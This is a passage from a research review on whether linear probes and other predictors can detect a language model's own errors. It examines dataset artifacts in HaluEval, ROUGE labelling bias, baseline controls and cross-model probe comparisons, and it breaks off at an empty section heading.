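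To test whether a model uses a signal that a probe can read, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. Zhao and colleagues did this for the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged this step, and the graph for the step contained a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. In another example, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Some features in the graphs therefore affect the answer, but two selected examples are not enough to determine how often the features that predict errors also cause them.

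*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which parts of a network feed a probe and which feed the output, then removes each group. For a probe that detects the concept of reasoning, removing the parts that feed only the probe changed none of the model's outputs. Removing those that feed only the output changed 92% of the outputs and left the probe's score almost the same. This is an extreme case because the concept was only weakly present in the prompts, and the probe was not an error predictor. But an error probe could also read activations that don't affect the output. It could still flag wrong answers, but changing those activations would not correct them.

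## Surface cues and leaked labels in probe scores

A probe trained to predict errors learns whatever separates the wrong answers in its data from the right ones, which may have little to do with the network's own mistakes. The wrong answers may be longer or use different words. The prompt may contain the correct answer, so the probe only has to detect whether the given answer matches it. Another model may have written the answers, so the probed network made no error and its activations only reflect how it processes the text. Held-out examples from the same dataset usually share these cues, so testing on them does not expose the problem.

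### Right answers from people, wrong answers from ChatGPT

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval*, a popular dataset for testing whether a detector can recognize false answers. They took 10,000 questions and their right answers from HotpotQA. They gave ChatGPT each question with a supporting passage and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer at most about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two such answers and picked the more plausible one. Because ChatGPT wrote all of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, a probe that recognizes its style can predict the label without checking any facts.

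In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) ran three language models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on HaluEval's questions, passages and ready-made answers. A linear probe on the last token of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.997 or 0.998 for all three models. On TruthfulQA, also with ready-made answers, it reached 0.904 to 0.915.

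Language models do far worse than the probe when asked directly whether an answer is false. Li, Cheng and colleagues showed ChatGPT one HaluEval answer at a time, and it judged 63% of them correctly. GPT-3 and Llama 2 were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The comparison is not quite fair, because the probe trains on labelled examples, but those examples could also teach it to recognise ChatGPT's style.

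A much simpler measure also works suspiciously well on HaluEval. Aiersilan computed how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention in the network's first layer. This single number, with no training, separated right from wrong HaluEval answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. On the other three datasets, the best of three layers gave only 0.49 to 0.77. Aiersilan attributes the HaluEval result to attention concentrating on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. However, the first layer has done very little processing, so its attention depends mostly on which tokens are present and their positions. If HotpotQA's correct answers are bare names and ChatGPT's false ones are often full sentences, a full stop at the end could be enough to identify many of the false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate such detectors,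 found that false answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer.

A classifier given only the answer's text would show how much these cues contribute, but Aiersilan's experiment doesn't include this baseline. Belikova and Rykov classify HaluEval as synthetic and warn that scores on synthetic data may reflect how the dataset was made and may not carry over to a model's natural mistakes.

### The correct answer in the prompt

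In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how much of the reported progress comes from such artifacts. They compared 22 detectors on six datasets, using 12 language models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran all 22 detectors on just one model, Llama 3.3 70B. On the other 11, they ran only a few detectors, on two of the datasets.

They describe four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, as having both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. They call the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, "live" because a model wrote the answers freely and the labels came later. Some of the AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B are:

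| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity to the reference answer | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Average log probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Variance of hidden states | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, a logistic regression on the differences between the hidden states of four upper layers. Their version of SAPLMA is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state at the last token. MIND trains on labels derived from the entropy of the output, so it needs no error labels. The last row is a logistic regression on how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers.

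The text similarity score never uses the network. It turns each answer into a vector with one entry per word, giving rare words more weight, and computes a cosine:

s = cos(tfidf(answer), tfidf(reference))

This score compares each answer with the reference answer, which a reader may not have. One of HaluEval's example questions asks which highway leads to Zilpo Road. The right answer, "U.S. Highway 60", scores 1 and the wrong answer, "U.S. Highway 70", scores less, so the score separates them perfectly. But a reader without the reference could not tell from the wording that "U.S. Highway 70" is false. This weakens Hussain and Kantarcioglu's argument that if the score reaches 0.98 on HaluEval, a probe with a similar result has found differences in wording, not signs of error in the network.

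The text score of 0.98 therefore shows that a detector can recover the labels by comparing each answer with the reference. This matters for a probe only if the prompt contains the reference. HaluEval does not require such a prompt, and neither ChatGPT in the original test nor the models in Aiersilan's study were given both answers together, so the score does not establish a leak in those experiments. The relevant baseline is a classifier trained on the answers without the reference.

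A second run provides stronger evidence. Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced HaluEval's ready-made answers with freely generated ones, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so most of its earlier performance depended on the ready-made answers. The leaked reference may not explain the whole drop, because the new answers also contain different kinds of mistakes.

SAPLMA's score of only 0.54 on the same HaluEval prompts is hard to reconcile with a simple leak. A similar probe scored 0.998 in Aiersilan's study, where each prompt contained a single answer. Scores on HaluEval evidently depend heavily on how researchers present the answers and which hidden states they read.

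### Answers written by other models

On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both reach 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, and both average 0.88 over the 12 models. Concatenating the hidden states of several layers, without DRIFT's differences, works equally well. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that supervised probes detect errors on HaluBench, while detectors that don't use error labels stay near chance. They also report that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

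The paper's own results are mixed. On HaluBench, MIND and two other methods that the paper classifies as label-free score 0.67, which is too high to be chance with 500 examples. The text similarity score is 0.77 there, although one of the paper's diagrams shows it at about 0.50 on the live datasets. On RAGTruth, one method scores 0.39 and the variance of hidden states scores 0.78. The remaining methods score between 0.43 and 0.57, which is roughly what guessing would produce. A guessing detector would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of trials if the test used all 500 RAGTruth answers, and between about 0.38 and 0.62 if it used only a held-out fifth.

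More important, the probed models did not write most of these answers. HaluBench and RAGTruth are fixed collections from 2024, with one stored answer and label per example, and most of the 12 models are newer, including Llama 3.3 70B. The probes read hidden states that a model computes while processing an existing answer. The probes may detect that the answer conflicts with its source, which is useful, but this is little evidence about whether a network's states predict its own errors. The HaluEval run with new answers comes closer to testing that, and DRIFT scored 0.62 on it.

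The variance result fits this reading. Llama wrote the ten sampled answers, but the label is for a stored answer that it did not write. An AUROC of 0.78 may mean that Llama's answers vary most on the prompts where other models also go wrong, in which case the signal depends more on the prompt than on any particular answer.

HaluBench also overlaps with the datasets it is supposed to check. *Token-Guard* (2026) lists six of HaluBench's sources, including HaluEval's question-answering examples and RAGTruth. The dataset page *PubMedQA subset of HaluBench* describes another part, whose wrong answers are altered versions made to look plausible. So HaluBench is partly synthetic, and unless Hussain and Kantarcioglu removed these parts, their cleanest positive result includes examples from the dataset they reject. If some sources contain more wrong answers than others, a probe could also score higher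 by detecting an example's source.

### When models write their own answers

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues had each model write its own answers, then tested 16 detectors on the same outputs. They used 17 datasets and four main models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with the references, and they left out refusals. The table compares SAPLMA with perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were on average and needs only output probabilities:

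| Task | Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | SAPLMA, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, Qwen3-14B | SAPLMA, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| RAGTruth | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Math | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Science | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Code | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Tool calls | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
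| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

SAPLMA usually scores highest, most clearly on tool calls and on Qwen's science questions, but it scores below perplexity on Qwen's code. No type of detector is best everywhere. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use output probabilities average 66.5 out of 100, compared with 66.1 for methods that use only text and 65.9 for white-box methods. White-box methods vary widely, though. On the same model, MIND averages 75.5 and another white-box method averages 56.7, and both train without error labels.

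The question-answering average includes HaluEval's questions, this time with each model's own answers. SAPLMA's averages of 0.74 to 0.81 on these datasets are a more realistic guide to its performance than 0.998.

The results on RAGTruth contradict those of Hussain and Kantarcioglu. SAPLMA scores 0.70 to 0.78 across the four models and MIND 0.63 to 0.84, compared with 0.46 and 0.51 in *PARALLAX*. Perplexity also works, at 0.62 to 0.74. One plausible reason is that a model's hidden states and probabilities are more informative about text it generated itself. But the two studies also differ in models, samples and labels. RAGTruth's human experts can disagree with GPT-4o-mini about what counts as an error, and some kinds of error may be easier to detect than others. Probing one model on its own answers and on another model's, with the same people labelling both, would separate these explanations.

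OpenHalDet still does not fully explain SAPLMA's advantage, because none of its 16 detectors is a classifier trained on the text or length of the answers. In the results by task, the lowest AUROC values are just above 0.50, although detectors that were only guessing should sometimes score below 0.50. This suggests that Li and colleagues reversed some rankings after seeing the results, which would turn 0.45 into 0.55. That would make weak detectors look slightly better but hardly affect the strong ones.

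### How the marking rule changes the ranking

Even when a model writes its own answers, a faulty marking rule can put surface cues into the labels. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which compares the words of an answer with those of the reference. If the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both has L words, precision P is L divided by the length of the answer, and recall R is L divided by the length of the reference. The score is

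ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

A common rule marks an answer as wrong if its score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Hartford" and a model answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". Precision is 1/6 and recall is 1, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29, and the rule marks the answer as wrong. With a one-word reference, the rule marks every answer longer than five words as wrong, so a detector that simply flags long answers would perform well.

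*The Illusion of Progress* compared this rule with the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini. Three people independently judged whether 200 answers by Mistral 7B were correct. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" verdicts, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included cases on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

Changing the labels changed which detector looked best. These are the AUROC values for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions:

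| Detector | ROUGE labels | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

eRank and EigenScore read hidden states but need no error labels. eRank measures how many independent directions the hidden states use, and EigenScore measures how far the hidden states of several sampled answers spread out. Both correlate strongly with answer length, at 0.80 and 0.89 for Mistral. With ROUGE labels they take the first two places, but with the judge's labels semantic entropy moves from fourth to first. (The paper describes perplexity's change as a drop of 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%.)

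The paper also tested length directly. When the prompt contained five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted Mistral's errors, as labeled by the judge, with a mean AUROC of 0.713 over three datasets. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best length measure was the variation in length between samples, at 0.751, while perplexity reached 0.784. Length can therefore be a real sign of error, but a detector that uses only length does not need hidden states.

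In another test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised a ROUGE-based AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 on Natural Questions, although the answers made the same claims.

These experiments cover detectors that need no error labels. The risk is probably greater for supervised probes, because a probe trained on ROUGE labels can learn to detect length directly. Refusals can cause a similar problem. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as errors, so a detector can raise its score by recognizing refusals, which are obvious from the text. OpenHalDet avoids this by excluding them.

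### Controls for a probe experiment

The most useful control is a classifier trained on the same labels and examples as the probe but given only the text of the question and answer. It should not see the reference answer unless the probe's prompt also contains it. A second baseline should use only length, like Di Cicco's prompt-length baseline for code. The probe's gain over these baselines is better evidence for internal signals than its AUROC alone. It also helps to try more than one text classifier. In Liu and colleagues' tests of BEATRICE, the strongest one on familiar datasets did badly on new ones.

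Researchers should also shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which should give an AUROC close to 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels, after training, and report an average of about 0.5. But any fixed set of scores gives that average, so this check cannot reveal a flaw in training. Retraining on shuffled labels can also expose the effect of picking the best layer on the test set. Aiersilan reports the best of 29 or 33 layers, with about 80 test examples per dataset. If 33 layers gave independent random scores, the best one would typically have an AUROC above 0.6. The effect is smaller for real layers, which are similar to one another, and it cannot explain a score of 0.998. Shuffling labels does not detect surface cues, because it also breaks the link between the cue and the label.

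All answers to a question should go in either the training data or the test data, not both. If a model answers a question ten times, most of the answers often have the same label, and a probe that has seen the question in training can do well by memorizing it. Memorizing questions would not help on HaluEval, which has one right and one wrong answer per question. Repeated facts are a more obvious danger in Aiersilan's fourth dataset, which contains 200 true and 200 false statements built from 78 facts about capitals, chemical elements, books and planets. Each true fact must appear more than twice on average, perhaps in different words, so a random split puts many facts in both training and test data. The probes' AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000 on this dataset could come largely from memorization. Holding out whole topics, as Azaria and Mitchell did, is a stricter test.

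To study a network's own errors, researchers need answers that the network itself wrote, each with a new label. If they read another model's states instead, they should report this, because it changes the signal, as Belikova and Rykov point out. A language model can label the answers if people check a sample. The sample should include long answers and correct answers worded differently from the reference, because automatic marking is most likely to fail on these.

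Finally, a study should test the trained probe on at least one dataset from a different source, because a cue specific to one dataset usually stops working on another. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench, its AUROC was 0.80 on HaluBench, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. (These scores come from a separate transfer test. In the main results, DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench.) A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it tended to rank right answers as more likely to be wrong than wrong ones. The best transfer score was 0.73, from HaluEval to HaluBench, but HaluBench includes HaluEval examples, so it is not a new dataset for that probe.

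## Comparison with predictors that cannot see the network's own states

A classifier trained on the text of questions and answers is a useful control for a probe, but there are stronger predictors that also don't use the network's internal states. They may use the network's output probabilities, its record on past questions, or a second language model given the same text. A predictor given the whole input and output loses no information in principle, because the hidden states are a function of the input and output. How well each predictor does in practice depends on how much it can learn from a limited number of error labels.

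### Correcting the confidence of ordinary classifiers

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, built a predictor called RED (Residual-based Error Detection) that starts from softmax confidence and learns to correct it. Let c be 1 if the classifier got a training example right and 0 if it got it wrong, and let ĉ be its softmax confidence. RED learns to predict the residual

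r = c − ĉ

If the classifier was 90% confident, r is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. RED uses a Gaussian process, which estimates r for a new case from similar training cases and also reports how uncertain that estimate is. The similarity of two cases is the sum of two terms:

k(i, j) = k_in(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k_out(pᵢ, pⱼ)

Here x is the raw input and p is the vector of output probabilities, and each term shrinks as the distance between the two cases grows. The final score is ĉ plus the estimated residual, and a low score predicts an error. For example, if the classifier is 90% confident but has often failed on similar cases, the estimated residual might be −0.5 and the score 0.4. If a case resembles nothing in the training data, the estimated residual is close to zero, so RED's score is close to the softmax confidence.

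This fallback helps explain why RED rarely does harm. Qiu and Miikkulainen tested it on 125 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables. By AUROC, it was significantly better than softmax confidence on 61 datasets, significantly worse on one, and not significantly different on 60. It was better than the method of Corbière and colleagues on 109 datasets and worse on none. Chance is very unlikely to explain a split of 61 to one, but these counts do not measure how large the gains were.

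In their image experiments, Qiu and Miikkulainen gave every method the classifier's logits instead of the picture, because a single pixel is not a meaningful feature in the way that a table column such as a patient's age is. RED still raised the average precision for errors, a measure close to AUPR, from 0.471 to 0.499 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.718 to 0.734 on CIFAR-100. With logits as input, RED uses almost the same information as a probability-only predictor. It also needs at least one mistake in its training data, so it cannot learn from a classifier that gets every training and validation example right.

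### A second language model as the reader

For text, a black-box predictor can take its features from another pretrained model. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* compares such a predictor with two that have access to the answering model. One of those two uses the answering model's hidden states and token probabilities, and the other uses only the probabilities. The black-box predictor uses the hidden states of a different language model that is given the question and the finished answer. Gemma 7B is used for the answers of both Llama models, and Llama 2 7B for Gemma's. All three predictors are random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees.

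The tasks are TriviaQA, CoQA (questions about a supplied text), translation and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The AUROC values are:

| Task and answering model | Own hidden states | Own probabilities | Another model's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Gemma 7B | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.879 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.897 | 0.811 | 0.925 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.843 |
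| CoQA, Gemma 7B | 0.762 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| CoQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.807 | 0.667 | 0.848 |
| CoQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.769 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| Translation, Gemma 7B | 0.855 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Translation, Llama 2 7B | 0.779 | 0.724 | 0.792 |
| Translation, Llama 3 8B | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.700 |
| MMLU, Gemma 7B | 0.833 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 0.719 | 0.698 | 0.732 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 0.830 | 0.793 | 0.766 |

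Predictors that use a model's own hidden states beat those that use its probabilities in all 12 rows, but predictors that use another model's hidden states beat both in five. Four of those five rows cover answers from Llama 2, the oldest of the three models, and none cover answers from Llama 3. This suggests that the result depends largely on which model has learned more. If the other model has learned the right answer, a predictor that uses its states can detect a wrong one without access to the model that wrote it.

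Gemma and Llama 2 each process the other's answers, so averaging over the two removes the effect of one model's states being better predictors overall. With this averaging, the other model's states score about 0.01 higher on average across the three tasks with free-text answers, while a model's own states score 0.03 higher on MMLU. So for these two models at least, a model's own states have no general advantage once the predictor can see the answer.

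The 0.925 for Llama 2 on TriviaQA may be partly due to how answers were labeled. The paper counts an answer as right if its ROUGE-1 word overlap with the reference is at least 0.3, and ROUGE-1 is related to the measure that penalizes long answers. One standard probability score, which needs no training, reaches only 0.565 on Llama 2's trivia answers, compared with 0.857 for Gemma and 0.838 for Llama 3. If Llama 2 often added text after its answer, the rule would have marked many right answers as wrong, and any model that reads the text could learn to spot those answers. Training a classifier on answer length alone would test this.

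For two of the three models, predictors that use hidden states also lose most of their advantage over those that use probabilities when tested on unfamiliar data. When they were trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on the other, the advantage fell from 0.013–0.032 to at most 0.011 for Gemma and Llama 3. For Llama 2, it stayed at 0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.14 on CoQA.

### Learning from the records of many models

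If another model can judge an answer as well as the model that wrote it, there is no reason to build a separate predictor for each model. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using fine-tuned language models instead of probes. Their predictor is given a question, with or without the answer, and the name of the model that responds. It is trained to reply "yes" if the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of "yes".

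They first trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, testing on about 3,500 questions. The AUROC values were:

| Predictor | Model that answers | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

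Qwen predicts both models' errors better than Llama does when the predictor can see the answer. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. The average score is 0.813 when a model judges its own answers and 0.830 when it judges the other's. The other model may well have an advantage here, because a model that gave a wrong answer often lacks the knowledge to recognize it as wrong.

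On the question alone, the averages are 0.755 for a model's own results and 0.743 for the other model's. The pattern is the same for a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where self-prediction leads by 0.009 on the question alone and trails by 0.014 with the answer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness. The leads on the question alone are small enough to be noise, but they do not rule out a weak signal from such information.

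Xiao and colleagues then trained a single Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. On MMLU, its AUROC averaged 0.866, compared with 0.825 for eight predictors each trained on one model's record, and it scored higher for every model. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's own errors better (0.867) than a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.835). For Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's record.

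Part of this gain comes from the amount of training, since the general predictor is trained on eight times as many answers as each specialized one. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until neither improved further, the general predictor's lead on Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the general predictor scored 0.781 from the question alone, 0.852 with the chosen letter and 0.890 with the full response. The wording and reasoning around the letter therefore contain useful information that a predictor can use without access to the model's internals. Moving to a new dataset mainly hurt calibration. On TriviaQA, a predictor trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896, about the same as one trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031.

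These experiments show that a black-box predictor can be very good. They provide less evidence about probes, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hidden states, and Xiao and colleagues did not test whether adding the original states would improve their predictor.

### How much the question gives away

An outside predictor can do fairly well with a small model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with 22.7 million weights to turn each question into a vector, and a classifier on those vectors to predict Llama 3 8B's errors. The encoder is too small to store many facts, and the classifier received nothing from Llama except labels marking its answers right or wrong. It still reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions.

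Seo and colleagues identify three properties of questions that make this possible:

- Topic. If Llama is good at science and poor at history, recognizing a history question is enough to predict a likely error.
- Form. A question with two options gives even a guesser a 50% chance.
- Incomplete references. Daniel Bernoulli worked in several fields, but one dataset accepts only "physics", so other true answers count as errors.

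A probe on Llama's states can use all of these too. Seo and colleagues therefore subtract the small encoder's AUROC from the probe's and treat the difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. To reduce the effect of topic, they also divided ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, so that training and test questions came from different domains. The AUROC values for Llama 3 8B before and after the change were:

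| Predictor | Original split | Separate domains |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoder, question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on Llama's hidden state | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Confidence in the first token | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| Confidence, one-word answers | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Probe and confidence, one-word answers | 0.890 | 0.761 |

On the original split, the encoder achieves most of the probe's performance from the question alone. When the training and test questions come from different domains, the probe's score falls sharply, but its lead over the encoder roughly doubles, from 0.06 to 0.13. The result therefore casts more doubt on high benchmark scores than on the value of hidden states. On a set of questions with long answers, however, separating the domains cut the probe's lead from 0.15 to 0.07.

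When Llama is told to answer in one word, its softmax confidence predicts its errors on new domains better than the probe does. The first token then presumably belongs to the answer rather than to an opening phrase, so its probability is more informative about the answer. Some of a probe's apparent benefit over output probabilities may therefore arise only because those probabilities were measured at an uninformative token.

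The subtraction is only a rough measure of what is specific to the model. A small encoder may not capture which people and places are obscure, although this is a public fact about the question that helps predict errors. A probe on another large language model is a harder test because that model was trained on similar texts and can identify which names are obscure.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

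A model can be familiar with a subject and still answer a question about it incorrectly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago, which would produce a correct answer to a question about where he studied or worked. For an obscure person, the model has no such link and may produce almost any city.

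Cheang and colleagues separated these kinds of error by blocking attention from later tokens to the subject's name. They counted an error as associated with the subject if blocking changed the output probabilities more than it did for an average correct answer. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated with the subject. Among the most popular subjects, the share was almost 30%.

They then trained predictors to separate each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 for testing:

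| Predictor for Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views predict unassociated errors almost as well as probes do, although they contain no information about Llama. A large part of what probes detect therefore seems to be Llama's unfamiliarity with a subject, which an outside predictor can estimate from how well known the subject is.

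Associated errors are much harder to detect, and Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is true. The last-token probe still scores 0.69 on these errors, while the answer's probability does no better than guessing. The gap is similar for Mistral 7B (0.63 against 0.46). Later work therefore overstates the finding when it says that the states behind such errors are indistinguishable from those behind correct answers.

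However, part of the 0.69 may come from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while correct answers fall on both sides of that average. A probe that measures only this dependence would therefore score above 0.5 without detecting anything about truth. On the other hand, the probe reads only the last layer, and a probe on a middle layer might score higher.

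### Self-probes and cross-model probes

The studies so far compare hidden states with quite different kinds of predictor. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made a closer comparison by training the same probe on different models' states. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K). Their procedure was:

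1. Let each model answer every question, and record whether it was right.
2. Give the same question to a source model and store its hidden state at the question's last token, at every fifth layer and the last one.
3. Train a logistic regression on these states to predict whether the target model was right.
4. Compare the self-probe, where source and target are the same model, with the best cross-model probe, where they differ.

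The comparison also included Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model built to turn text into vectors, as a source. If a model's states contain information about its errors that other models' states lack, the self-probe should be the most accurate.

On the full test sets, probes using a model's own states usually predicted its errors no better than probes using other models' states. This was true for math, and for Qwen and Llama on factual questions. The probe using Gemma's own states had a small but significant lead on factual questions. However, Gemma's states were also usually the best source for predicting the other models' errors, so that lead may only mean that Gemma represents questions better.

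Ashuach and colleagues argue that these results hide a real difference, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. Suppose Gemma's states indicate only whether Gemma will succeed. A probe using that signal to predict Llama's success would be right on about four out of five factual questions, even though the signal contains nothing specific to Llama. A self-probe could therefore have access to private information and still show no advantage.

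They therefore repeated the comparison on the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. They kept the probes trained on the full dataset because, on this subset, the target's label is always the opposite of the source's. A cross-model probe trained on the subset could learn to predict whether the source model will succeed and reverse that prediction, which would give it a high score without any information about the target's states.

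In the main analysis, the self-probe won in all nine combinations of target model and factual dataset, with both linear probes and small neural networks. It had no consistent advantage on math. A second analysis added the larger Qwen3-32B as both a target and a source. These are the differences in AUROC between the self-probe and the best cross-model probe, averaged over layers:

| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreement | MATH, disagreement |
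|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All the positive differences on disagreement questions in this table are statistically significant. On Mintaka, only Llama's difference remained significant after Qwen3-32B was added to the sources, so a stronger outside model can narrow the gap.

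Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage on facts as about 5%, but this does not mean five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

(self − other) / (1 − other)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe beats the best cross-model probe by 0.034, which is 6.8% of the distance from the cross-model probe's score to a perfect score. The cross-model probe therefore scores about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53, both close to guessing. The difference rises to 0.081 at the best single layer.

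Even this small gap probably overstates how much extra information the self-probe has. If a cross-model probe relies partly on signs that the source model will succeed, those signs predict the wrong outcome for the target model whenever only one of the two is right. The disagreement subset contains only such questions, so it penalizes this reliance, while the self-probe faces no such penalty. For example, if both models were right half the time, a probe that detected only the source model's success would have an AUROC of 0.8 on the full set and 0 on the disagreement subset.

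Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreement questions are harder. They reply that difficulty should lower both probes' scores equally, but the cross-model probes' scores fall further. The penalty would also make them fall further. But the penalty can arise only if the source model's states contain information about that model's own success beyond what any reader could learn from the question. So the experiment is good evidence that model-specific signals exist for factual questions, but weak evidence about their size.

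*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly found that models' own explanations help predict their behavior better than explanations from other models do, even when those models are stronger.

The advantage on facts also appears in the layers where memory should matter. It is close to zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive around layers 10 to 15 (a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the probed layers), and grows toward the end. Research on factual recall, including work by Cheang and colleagues, finds that the middle layers carry information about the subject to the token where the answer begins. What a particular model retrieves there depends on what it has learned, so another model's states may not reveal it.

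For math, a model's own activations give no consistent advantage at any depth. On MATH the difference stays around zero, and on GSM1K other models' probes do better at most layers. The GSM1K result is less certain because each pair of models disagrees on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure determines its difficulty and that any competent model can read that structure.

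Another of their tests measured how much of the signal comes from the subject of the question. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, for example by listing them after "This text discusses", and trained probes on the target model's states for this shortened text. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the probes kept about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing, and on Mintaka about half. They also kept three-quarters on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" marks an advanced topic. On GSM1K, whose problems involve things like savings accounts, the probes did no better than guessing.

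The full test set is the relevant one for catching errors, because picking out the disagreement questions requires knowing which model is right. However, a user with a second model can compare the two models' answers, and if they contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

### States at the answer

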